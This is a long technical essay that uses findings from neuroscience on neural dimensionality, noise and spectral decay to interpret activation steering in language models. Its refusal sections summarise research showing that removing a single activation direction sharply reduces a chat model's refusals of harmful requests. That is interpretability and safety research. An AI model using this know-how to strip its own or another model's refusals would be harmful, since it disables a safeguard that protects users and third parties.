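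The middle row of the table suggests that a compromise is possible, and Bernardi and colleagues found one in the brain. Two monkeys learned to hold or release a button in response to four images, under two sets of rules that switched without warning. The resulting eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before each image appeared, decoders could read nearly all of the 35 groupings from every area, with an average accuracy of 0.70 to 0.75. Very few of the groupings generalised. The ones that generalised best were the current set of rules and the reward on the previous trial, in all three areas, and the previous action, in the prefrontal areas only. A simulated, perfectly box-shaped arrangement with the same generalisation had a lower average accuracy than the brain's arrangement, which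 was closer to a distorted box.

After the image appeared, their decoder could identify the current set of rules from activity in one of the prefrontal areas with an accuracy of about 0.9, but a decoder trained on some conditions was at chance on the others. High decoding accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a single steering vector will work across contexts. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (2026) reports a reversal in people playing a game with prey on a screen. A classifier trained to tell left from right using activity for the player's own position scored 0.73 on the prey the player had chosen, but 0.32 on the other prey, well below chance, because the direction had reversed. A reversal like this in a language model would produce the backwards steering that Tan and colleagues saw on almost half the inputs in several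 datasets.

The balance between flexibility and generalisation can also shift while the task stays the same. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons while two macaques learned from scratch that a particular pairing of colour and shape predicted a reward. At first, decoders could read colour, shape and the pairing. With practice, decoding accuracy fell for colour and shape but held steady for the pairing, and the share of variance along the first principal direction rose from 47% to 58%. When the team introduced new stimuli, the responses lined up with those to the old ones. The task's complexity had not changed, so the fall in dimensionality must have come from learning. The monkeys practised only one rule, though, whereas a language model trains on a huge variety of text, so the model may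 not develop such a compact representation for any one behaviour.

*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025) adds some evidence from an intervention. High-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, and decoders then generalised less well between conditions.

### One contrast set, one direction

Most prompts don't vary along a smooth scale such as time or angle, so the formula with ranges and correlation lengths is hard to apply to a language model. Gao and colleagues also treat a simpler case, in which an experiment has P separate stimuli and the dimensionality is at most P. Subtracting the overall mean reduces this limit to P − 1. An averaged contrast set has only two conditions, prompts with the behaviour and prompts without it, so its limit is one dimension. A difference in means will always give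 a single direction, however many directions the model uses for the behaviour, so finding one is no evidence of the behaviour's dimensionality. That evidence has to come from how the direction affects the model and whether other prompts give the same direction.

Refusal is the best-studied example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga, when they added it to the activations, and sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests when they removed it. These results are much stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a difference in means alone. But the prompts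 used to find the direction and to test it were all either harmful instructions or ordinary harmless ones, so in the terms of the reaching experiment, the task had one parameter with two settings.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used a richer task, with 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons. Some were unsafe, some required abilities the model lacks, some treated it as a person, and some were too incomplete to answer. The direction clearly changed with the prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the 11 directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy grouped together.

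The moderate cosines should be interpreted with care because most of the 11 directions start from the same average over benign prompts. If this average and the averages for two kinds of refusal were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign average would meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of this size could therefore arise even if the kinds of refusal had nothing in common beyond differing from the benign prompts.

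Although the directions differed in angle, adding any of them made three models refuse more harmful requests and more benign ones, at similar rates. The style of refusal varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing information. Geometry may explain the similar rates. If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5, each would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so pushing along any one of them would mostly mean pushing along what they share. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while a long tail of specialised features affected style.

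Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. One direction seemed to be enough to induce refusal, but these remaining refusals suggest that the behaviour had further components.

### How many directions control refusal

A direction derived from prompts is only one of the directions that might control a behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure to search activation space for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights, and every direction in it should control refusal. All the models they tested, from three families, had cones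 of up to five dimensions, although control became less reliable as the dimension rose. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 1,536.

This is compatible with the earlier result, although the titles of later papers suggest a dispute. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough for their prompts, while the dimension of a cone is closer to a count of the alternative directions.

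Wollschläger and colleagues also found a problem with the simple overlap argument behind premise 3, which assumes that perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. When they removed the activations' component along one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also expressed the other direction less strongly, because the nonlinear layers in between mix the two. They found directions where removing one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer only by optimising for that property.

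In October 2026, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* set out to measure refusal's steering dimensionality, the minimum number of directions needed to control it. Control must improve as directions are added up to that number and then level off, both for inducing refusal and for suppressing it. Only coherent responses count as successes. The team tested up to five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deriving them from 200 contrast pairs with three standard methods.

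They studied two kinds of refusal. For refusal triggered by safety training, they contrasted harmful questions with harmless ones. For refusal in general contexts, each pair used the same harmless question, followed once by an answer that declined and once by an answer that helped. They tested suppression on harmful questions alone, harmful questions with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and both harmful and harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything.

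For safety refusals, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more helped little. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with the cones. For general refusal, even five directions failed, and the two models failed in different ways. In Llama, the ability to induce refusal largely stopped improving after three directions with one of the methods, and suppression was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, suppression changed the refusals but also made the text much less coherent, and the team suggests that the directions may be entangled with more general abilities. Directions from the safety contrast had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything.

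Five directions from this particular contrast weren't enough for control of general refusal to level off under both interventions, so the study has no measured value for that behaviour's steering dimensionality. The result doesn't show that general refusal is high-dimensional, because a single direction found by direct search might be enough, though it's also possible that even six directions wouldn't be.

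The two contrasts also take their activations from different points. The safety contrast uses a question that the model has yet to answer, while the general contrast uses the last token of a finished answer. The general directions may therefore describe what a completed refusal looks like more than the state that leads a model to refuse. If so, they would be poor controls however few dimensions the behaviour needs. Repeating the safety experiment with finished answers would help separate the two explanations. If one direction still controlled safety refusals, the difference in results would more likely come from the behaviour than from how the team built the contrast.

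## Noise: how well a steering direction can be estimated

Under Premise 1, noise is also a cause of dimensionality. It affects steering more directly too, because researchers estimate a steering vector from a limited number of examples that differ in many ways besides the target behaviour. Neuroscientists have a theory of which noise averages out and which remains. Much of this theory applies to steering, but the noise in a language model has a different source.

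### Noise that averages away and noise that stays

If an animal sees the same picture twice, a neuron in its visual cortex will usually respond differently each time. *Neural population coding* distinguishes two ways in which a pair of neurons can be correlated. Signal correlation is the similarity of their average responses across different stimuli, so it is high for two neurons that both prefer vertical lines. Noise correlation is the similarity of their fluctuations around those averages when the same stimulus is repeated.

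When neurons fluctuate independently, pooling more of them reduces the noise. Suppose a decoder estimates the tilt of a line, and its estimate from a single neuron has a variance of 10 deg². With N independent neurons the variance is 10/N, so the typical error is 0.32 degrees with 100 neurons and 0.03 degrees with 10,000.

Now suppose the neurons also share a fluctuation that changes their activity exactly as a slight tilt of the line would. No decoder can tell this fluctuation from a real tilt, so its variance, ε, adds to the variance of every estimate. Neuroscientists usually work with the linear Fisher information I, which is one divided by the variance of the best linear estimate. If I₀ is the information without the shared fluctuation, then

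1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

The information I can't exceed 1/ε, however large I₀ becomes. If ε is 0.01 squared degrees, 10,000 neurons give a typical error of 0.105 degrees instead of 0.03, and adding more neurons can't reduce it below 0.1.

Shared fluctuations of this kind are called information-limiting correlations. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains why we should expect them in the cortex, where neurons get their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. Shared noise in other directions doesn't impose this limit, and can even help a decoder if it leaves less noise along the line between the two average responses.

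### Conflicting evidence from the mouse

It is hard to tell whether real populations reach such a limit. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time from the visual cortex of mice watching drifting stripes. Information about the direction of drift rose as they added neurons, but each new neuron contributed less. When they removed the noise correlations by shuffling each neuron's trials separately, information rose linearly. A curve with a ceiling fitted the unshuffled data better than a straight line. According to that curve, tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the available information, in an area with at least 283,000, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the few hundred neurons in each recording.

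Carsen Stringer and Marius Pachitariu recorded up to 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, according to *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), an account from their research institute, Janelia. The neurons' pooled activity could distinguish stripes whose angles differed by only 0.3 degrees, about a hundred times finer than mice seem to manage in behavioural tests. Stringer concluded that the mice's poor performance comes from processing elsewhere in the brain rather than a shortage of information in the visual cortex. These results don't rule out a ceiling on precision, but any ceiling must be high.

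*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) reanalysed recordings by Stringer's team of about 18,000 to 21,000 neurons in each of five mice, and found no ceiling on information as the number of neurons increased. The largest noise directions overlapped with the signal, but not by enough to impose a limit. In a fit to one mouse's data, information grew as N to the power 0.517, where N is the number of neurons, so doubling N would add about 43%.

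They also examined the method behind an earlier report of a ceiling, in which correlated noise appeared to constrain groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The method keeps only a few directions of the activity, and it showed a ceiling even in simulated populations that had none. They add that a curve with a ceiling can fit a limited recording very well even if no ceiling exists, which also weakens Kafashan and colleagues' conclusion. But they extrapolated their own result too, from power laws fitted to the recorded neurons, and the information in the cortex can't exceed what the retina supplies. It seems to me an open question whether the visual cortex has enough neurons to come near a limit.

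Kafashan and colleagues also found that about 38% of the principal directions of the noise held 90% of its variance, but a decoder restricted to those directions recovered only 59% of the information about the stimulus. Recovering 90% of the information took 87% of the directions. A dimensionality computed from variances reflects the directions in which activity fluctuates most, and these can be a poor guide to the directions that distinguish one stimulus from another.

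### From repeated trials to different prompts

A language model has no trial noise of this kind. It computes the same activations each time it processes the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences, and randomness enters only when it picks the next token. Researchers can also read all d coordinates of an activation, whereas neuroscientists sample a small share of the neurons. Variation between prompts takes the place of trial noise, and the number of examples, rather than the number of neurons recorded, limits how well a steering direction can be estimated.

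Random variation between prompts, such as differences in topic, behaves like independent noise and shrinks in the average as the number of examples grows, but a confound that all the examples share does not. Suppose the impatient answer in Braun's contrast set had always been labelled A. Every paired difference would then include the difference between writing A and writing B, and so would the steering vector, no matter how many prompts were used. Shuffling the labels removes this confound, but others are harder to remove. For example, a refusal is usually shorter than a helpful answer and often opens with an apology.

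A shared confound therefore limits accuracy, much as ε does. If its contribution is perpendicular to the true direction and r times as long, the cosine between the estimated and true directions can't exceed 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.89 when r is 0.5. A researcher can often remove a confound by writing a better contrast set, but no decoder can remove information-limiting noise in the brain, because it looks exactly like the signal.

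### The error in a difference in means

A simple calculation shows how much error the random variation leaves. Suppose a researcher averages n independent examples with the behaviour and n without it. The estimated vector is the true difference v plus an error e. Averaging n examples divides their variance by n, so the mean squared length of the error is

|e|² = (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it) / n

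Bhattarai and Alhanai define the signal-to-noise ratio of a contrast set as

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

so the mean squared length of the error is |v|²/(n·SNR). In a space with many dimensions, the error will usually be nearly perpendicular to v. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the cosine between the estimated and true directions:

cosine ≈ |v| / √(|v|² + |e|²) = 1/√(1 + 1/(n·SNR))

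| SNR | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With an SNR of 0.01 and 100 examples per class, the estimation error is as long as the true difference, and with 1,000 per class it is about a third as long.

The measured SNR is too high by about 1/n, where n is the number of activations in each group, because estimation error makes the measured difference longer. Two groups of 100 activations drawn from the same distribution would have a measured SNR of about 0.01, even though the true difference between them is zero.

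The other complication reduces the error. Most contrast sets consist of pairs that share a prompt, so much of the variation between prompts cancels, and the error then depends on how much the paired differences vary. Suppose a single paired difference typically has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction. Putting n = 1 into the formula gives an effective 1/SNR of 1/0.3² − 1, or about 10.1. With 250 pairs, the cosine rises to 1/√(1 + 10.1/250), or 0.98. Random error can therefore be small at ordinary sample sizes even when the individual differences look very noisy.

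### Where the error points

The formula for the cosine doesn't include dimensionality. For a given total variance, the error has the same average length whether that variance is spread over five directions or 5,000. If each extra direction added a fixed amount of noise, the SNR would fall, but only because the total variance would rise.

Dimensionality determines which way the error points. Suppose both classes have the same within-class variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d along their principal directions. The error's mean squared component along the i-th direction is 2λᵢ/n, so the error is largest where the activations vary most. To find how much the activations vary along the error itself, average the variances, weighting each by the error's squared component in that direction:

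variance along the error = Σλᵢ² / Σλᵢ

Dividing by the total variance, Σλᵢ, gives the share that lies along the error:

share = Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/PR

The share of within-class variance along the estimation error is one divided by the participation ratio. This share is about 2.1% for the earlier 1/n cloud, which has a participation ratio of 48, and 0.024% if all 4,096 variances are equal.

It isn't obvious which of these clouds is better for steering, because the side effects depend on how the later layers respond to the error. In the cloud with a participation ratio of 48, the error runs along directions in which prompts naturally differ, such as topic or language, so adding the vector may push the text towards a particular topic. The error resembles ordinary variation more when the participation ratio is low, because its squared length is 2PR/n times the variance of the activations along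 it. With 250 examples per class and a steering strength of 1, the error moves an activation by about 0.6 standard deviations in this cloud, which is within the normal range. In the cloud with equal variances, it moves the activation by about 5.7 standard deviations, into a region that ordinary text rarely reaches.

### Learning a concept from a few pictures

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) studied the same estimate to explain how people learn a new visual concept from a handful of examples. They propose that a single neuron downstream of the visual system sets its input weights to the difference between the average responses to two concepts. The neuron uses this difference in means to classify new pictures, whereas steering adds it to the activity.

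The test used an image network that models part of the primate visual system. The 1,000 concepts tested, such as coatis and numbats, were ones the network had not seen in training. Given five pictures of each of two concepts, the rule matched new pictures to the right concept 98.6% of the time on average. With one picture of each, the average was 92.0%. With five pictures and an untrained network, accuracy was 56%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

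Their theory predicts the error rate from the shapes of the two clouds of responses. If the clouds have the same size and shape, the score that determines accuracy is mainly

score = ½ · S / √(1/(D·m) + O/m + O)

Here S is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by the variance within one cloud, m is the number of examples per concept, and D is the participation ratio of a cloud. O is the signal-noise overlap, which is large when responses vary a lot along the line joining the two centres. Sorscher and colleagues call the whole score a signal-to-noise ratio, but unlike Bhattarai and Alhanai's SNR, it depends on dimensionality and overlap.

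The term 1/(D·m) comes from the estimation error. The neuron measures how far a new picture's response lies along the estimated direction, so variation along the error adds noise to the measurement. Only 1/D of the variance lies along the error. Quadrupling the dimensionality therefore shrinks this term as much as quadrupling the number of pictures. The final O is not divided by m, so adding examples does not remove it. A classifier that also took the shape of the clouds into account could give less weight to the noisy directions, but a difference in means uses only their centres.

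*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applied the theory to networks solving visual puzzles, and the theory again predicted their errors accurately. The paper lists three ways to generalise better: a stronger signal, more dimensions and less overlap between signal and noise.

The benefit of high dimensionality doesn't fully transfer to steering. An error in the estimated direction affects a classifier only to the extent that new points vary along that error, and in a high-dimensional cloud they hardly do. Steering adds the whole vector to the activation, including the error. Overlap makes the two clouds harder for a classifier to separate, but it also means that the steering vector points in a direction in which activations already vary, which may help keep the steered activation within its normal range.

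### Separation as a predictor of steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested several of these quantities on language models in September 2026. They used two models each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of their 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 covered personality traits and attitudes, five covered truthfulness and seven covered safety. They built each vector from half of a dataset and measured steerability on the other half. They repeated this at different layers and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

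They compared steerability with four properties of the activations they had used to build the vector:

- SNR, as defined above.
- Mean alignment, the average cosine between the individual paired differences and the steering vector.
- Manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates the two classes. It is found by projecting the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until no flat boundary reliably separates them. The fewer dimensions the classes need, the higher the capacity.
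- Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated by applying Two-NN to the paired differences.

They also ran a synthetic test because nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model. They made artificial activations by adding a target feature to between 20 and 120 background features, chosen at random from a much larger set whose directions overlapped. Examples with and without the behaviour differed only in the average strength of the target feature. They measured the cosine between the difference in means and the target's true direction over 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each.

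| Measure | Correlation with steerability, six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer | Rank correlation with accuracy of the vector, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

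SNR was the best predictor overall. Its correlation with steerability across all the models was 0.76, or about 58% of the variance. The column that controls for layer is the most useful for choosing which behaviours to steer, because it removes differences between layers and leaves differences between datasets. In that column, the correlation for SNR was still 0.74, while the correlation for intrinsic dimension fell almost to zero. Intrinsic dimension probably changes with depth in the network, as steerability does, but is little help in predicting how steerable a particular behaviour is. In all six models, its correlation with steerability was negative for the personality datasets (−0.07 to −0.29) and positive for the safety datasets (0.40 to 0.62).

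Part of the correlation with SNR may arise because vector length affects both measurements. Bhattarai and Alhanai add multiples of the raw difference vector, so a longer vector gives a larger push at the same strength setting and tends to produce a steeper slope. Its squared length is also the numerator of SNR. On the personality datasets, they tested the numerator and denominator separately, and SNR predicted better than either in five of the six models. Mean alignment, which doesn't change when all the differences are rescaled, predicted nearly as well as SNR, so length can't be the whole explanation.

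The paper interprets the synthetic test as evidence that SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how close the estimated vector is to the true direction. But the synthetic result already follows from the formula for the cosine between the two, because with a fixed number of examples, the vector's expected accuracy depends only on the SNR. The overlap between features doesn't appear in the formula, and in the test its correlation with SNR was only −0.01. The test confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that random error makes some behaviours hard to steer in a real model.

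There is some reason to doubt that it is. With a few hundred pairs, random error should often be small. Braun and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular vectors that steer about equally well, and these can't all be close to one true direction. They found that mean alignment and separation along the steering vector predict reliable steering, but they take both as signs of whether the behaviour has a single direction at all. In the model with colours and shapes, a strong mixed response made the step from blue to red depend on the shape. The paired differences would then disagree, and both SNR and mean alignment would fall, however precisely a researcher knew the average difference.

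Larger contrast sets could help distinguish the two explanations. If random error is the problem, using ten times as many examples to build the vector should make a behaviour with a low SNR easier to steer. If the behaviour has no single direction, the vector will converge but still steer poorly. The second explanation seems more likely to me for paired data, although a behaviour with very low alignment could have both problems.

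Bhattarai and Alhanai's results are correlations, based on one method of building steering vectors and on multiple-choice answers. They are evidence against intrinsic dimension as a predictor of whether the target behaviour will change. They don't test the participation ratio of the within-class activations, which determines the direction of the estimation error. The study also didn't measure side effects, so it can't show whether either kind of dimensionality predicts them.

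## Spectral decay in the brain

The decay of the covariance spectrum, the last item in premise 1, mostly restates low dimensionality, but there is a theory of why a population should have one slope rather than another. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) started from a trade-off. A population carries the most information when its responses are uncorrelated and fill many dimensions, which gives a flat spectrum, but correlated responses in fewer dimensions are more robust. In mouse visual cortex, they found a spectrum between these extremes, with the n-th variance falling roughly as 1/n. They also proved that if the variances fell more slowly, the population's responses could not change smoothly with the image.

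### Separating signal from noise

The team recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time while awake mice looked at 2,800 photographs, each shown twice. They needed the second showing because ordinary principal component analysis can't separate variance caused by the photographs from variance caused by trial noise.

Their method, cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), finds the principal directions from one showing and then measures how far both responses to each photograph lie along each direction. Multiplying the two measurements and averaging over photographs estimates the signal variance. If the signal along one direction has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, ordinary PCA gives 5, but cvPCA gives 1 because the noise from the two showings is independent and averages to zero in the product.

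Photographs also have a power-law spectrum, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the cortex's spectrum might come from the photographs. To check, Stringer and colleagues filtered the photographs to remove these correlations, a process called whitening. The neural variances still fell as 1/n.

### Why a smooth code needs a steep spectrum

The theorem concerns a population's average responses to stimuli that vary along d independent dimensions. The argument is easiest to follow when d is 1, as with stripes that differ only in their angle. As the angle goes once round the circle, the response traces a closed loop in state space. Any such loop is a sum of waves that complete one cycle, two cycles, and so on as the angle goes round. Suppose each wave has its own pair of perpendicular directions, so that the waves are the principal components, and let λₖ be the variance of the wave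 with k cycles.

1. When the angle changes slightly, a wave with k cycles changes k times as fast as a wave of the same size with one cycle. It therefore contributes k²λₖ to the mean squared rate of change of the response.
2. The whole response has a mean squared rate of change of Σ k²λₖ.
3. If λₖ falls as k^−α, the terms of this sum fall as k^(2−α). With infinitely many waves, the total is finite only if α is greater than 3.
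4. With d stimulus dimensions, the number of waves that have at most k cycles along each dimension grows as k^d. The n-th component then has about n^(1/d) cycles and contributes about n^(2/d)·λₙ. The total is finite only if α − 2/d is greater than 1.

This gives the bound:

α > 1 + 2/d

The result also holds for components that aren't waves. Waves are the slowest-changing set of independent components, so any other set would need a spectrum at least as steep.

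Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) point out in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* that the bound strictly applies only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. A finite population has finitely many components, so the sum can't be infinite. But as finer waves are included, the sum behaves very differently on either side of the bound. The table shows the mean squared rate of change for d = 1, divided by the total variance.

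| Exponent α | First 50 waves | First 5,000 waves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fine waves make almost no difference when α is 4. When α is 2, they account for little of the variance but nearly all of the response to a small change in angle. Two almost identical stimuli would then evoke quite different activity, making it hard for a downstream neuron to respond to both in the same way.

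For d = 1, 4 and 8, the exponent must exceed 3, 1.5 and 1.25 respectively. Photographs vary in so many ways that the bound for them is presumably close to 1. A measured exponent near 1 therefore attracted attention, because it suggested that the cortex spreads its responses over as many dimensions as it can without losing smoothness.

The theory also predicts that simpler stimuli produce steeper spectra, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this with sets of images that varied along fewer dimensions. According to an abstract for a talk on the study at ENS in Paris, the measured decay was as slow as the bound permitted. This fits the ceiling that Gao and colleagues derived, which also depends on activity being smooth. If the theory is right, the slope of the spectrum partly reflects the experimenter's choice of stimuli.

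The bound is a necessary condition for smoothness but not a sufficient one. It rules out a smooth code with a flat spectrum, but a code with a steep spectrum may still not be smooth. Suppose the response to an angle θ is (cos 1,000θ, sin 1,000θ). All the variance lies in two dimensions, so the spectrum is about as steep as it can be. But changing the angle by less than a fifth of a degree moves the response to the opposite side of the circle, and the mean squared rate of change is a million times the variance, far more than for anything in the table.

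### The reanalysis

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) identified a flaw in cvPCA. It measures signal variance correctly along any given direction, but it chooses the directions using signal and noise together. Suppose the signal has variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and noise adds nothing to the first and 5 to the second. The total variances are 4 and 6, so cvPCA ranks the second direction first and returns a spectrum of 1, 4 instead of 4, 1. More often, the noise tilts the directions, so each estimate mixes large and small signal variances. This makes the estimates more even, and the spectrum looks flatter than it is.

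Pospisil and Pillow simulated data with the same noise as the mouse recordings and a known power law. cvPCA underestimated the exponent whether or not the signal and noise varied along the same directions, though the error was smaller when they did. Pospisil and Pillow's alternative estimates the averages of the signal variances, their squares, their cubes and so on, without estimating individual directions. These averages can be calculated without bias from two showings of each stimulus. The method then finds the spectrum that best reproduces them.

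A broken power law fitted better than a single one in all seven of the original recordings. The first ten variances fell with an exponent of about 0.5, and the rest fell with an average exponent of 1.20, compared with 1.01 from cvPCA. This evidence suggests that the cortex is not right at the edge of smoothness, but that conclusion depends on d, which is unknown for photographs. An exponent of 1.20 satisfies the bound if d is more than 10, but an exponent of 1.01 requires d to be more than 200.

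Compared with a 1/n spectrum, dimensionality was higher by one measure and lower by the other. The participation ratio was 1.68 times higher, but capturing 75% of the variance took only 357 directions instead of 902. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested, which is true only of the second measure.

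In a calculation with 10,000 directions, the first ten, which Pospisil and Pillow call dominant, hold about 30% of the variance under both the broken power law and a 1/n spectrum. The broken power law divides that 30% more evenly, so the largest direction has about 6% of the total variance instead of 10%, which raises the participation ratio. Past the tenth direction, the variances fall faster than under 1/n, which lowers the 75% count.

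Pospisil and Pillow also question whether smoothness explains the spectrum at all. They cite earlier work on efficient coding, which found that the best spectrum depends on noise in the input. An efficient code flattens the spectrum when the input is clean, but averages over inputs when they are noisy, which makes the spectrum fall steeply. A broken power law could therefore come from noise in the visual input, without any constraint on smoothness.

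The claim that responses to photographs fill many dimensions has held up better. Both analyses give far more than the dozen dimensions commonly estimated in motor cortex. The responses could still have few intrinsic dimensions, like Perich's folded crane. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* tested this on the same recordings with an estimator that allows for curvature, and found about 150 dimensions. That is close to the participation ratio, so the responses do not seem to lie on a folded low-dimensional surface. For a random 32 of the photographs, the estimate fell to about 15.

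### From mice to people

Evidence from other species is less direct. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaque primary visual cortex, but the estimate relies on cvPCA and only 166 neurons.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used brain scans of people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs several times. The scans measure blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. The team found directions along which two sets of responses varied together, then measured the shared variance on held-out photographs. This removes noise that differs between showings and patterns that arise by chance in one set of photographs. They also averaged over neighbouring directions, in bins that widened with rank, which let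 them detect signal too weak to measure in any single direction.

The shared variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in rank, with a similar slope in every participant. When the team shuffled the photographs, the spectrum dropped to around zero, and the real values were about ten times the upper limit of the shuffled ones. Participants also shared many of the directions once the team rotated one person's responses to match another's. In a frontal region that isn't mainly visual, the variance was about ten times lower but fell off similarly, so the slope may not be specific to vision.

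Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex is ill-defined, because the spectrum has no natural end and any estimate depends on how many photographs and voxels the experiment used. That is true of counts of every detectable direction, but not of the participation ratio. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.6, which has a participation ratio of about 4.5 even with infinitely many components.

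As Gauthaman and colleagues warn, the exponent of 1.6 can't be compared with the mouse values because it depends on the estimator. Ghosh and colleagues applied cvPCA to the same collection of scans and found exponents close to 1 in the areas where a power law fitted. The two teams also divided the cortex differently, so the estimator may not explain the whole gap, but the gap between 1 and 1.6 is far larger than the one between the mouse exponents and the smoothness threshold.

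The areas where Ghosh and colleagues found a poor fit lie late in the visual pathway and include TE1 and TE2 in the temporal lobe. Their threshold for a good fit was lenient, since a straight line had to explain only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the variances. The poor fits are therefore reasonable evidence against a universal power law, although weak signals in a small area could also spoil a fit. Effective rank was higher in later areas, so the lack of a power law doesn't mean they use fewer dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these areas are specialised for particular tasks, and they found something similar in an artificial network. After training without labels, the network's responses to images followed a power law. Further training to recognise particular categories raised its accuracy, but its responses no longer followed a power law.

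If the same is true of language models, fine-tuning one into a chat assistant could change the shape of its spectrum as well as its behaviour. But this experiment used a small image classifier, so it is weak evidence about language models.

### Does dimensionality keep growing?

If a spectrum has no natural end, recording more neurons should keep revealing new dimensions. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes how Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory tested this by recording a million neurons across the mouse cortex nearly simultaneously. Dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of a limit. Half of the variance lay within sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. The remaining dimensions had no obvious connection to behaviour, and their activity patterns were fine-grained and spread across the cortex.

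Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, seem to have found the opposite. They imaged the whole brains of young zebrafish while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously, and analysed about 2,000 small regions per fish, each probably containing several neurons. As they included more regions, chosen at random, the participation ratio rose and then levelled off. For a very large population, they showed that

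PR → (average variance of a neuron)² / (average squared covariance between two neurons)

If every neuron has a variance of 1 and the average squared covariance between pairs of neurons is 0.01, the participation ratio is about 50 with 100 neurons, 91 with 1,000 and 99 with 10,000, and it never passes 100. It would grow without limit only if the average squared covariance shrank towards zero as the population grew, which could happen if an experimenter kept adding neurons from new, unrelated circuits.

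Most of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things. If sixteen directions hold half of the variance in the mouse recordings, the sum of the squared shares is at least 16 × (1/32)², or 1/64, so the participation ratio, which is the reciprocal of that sum, can't exceed 64 however many neurons are recorded. The dimensions that keep appearing must have little variance, so they hardly affect the participation ratio. Reports of unlimited growth and of a plateau can therefore both be correct for the same brain.

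This is a reason to be careful with the word "dominant" when discussing steering. Many directions have little variance, and neuroscientists don't yet know what most of them do. Recordings by Kafashan and colleagues showed that such directions can still carry information.

### Tests in artificial networks

Experimenters can't change the spectrum of a mouse's cortex to see whether its vision becomes fragile, but they can do this with an artificial network. Nassar and colleagues, including Kenneth Harris, who also worked on the mouse study, did so in 2020. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a penalty whenever the variances after the tenth departed from 1/n. They then tested the networks with adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm makes small changes to an image to cause a mistake.

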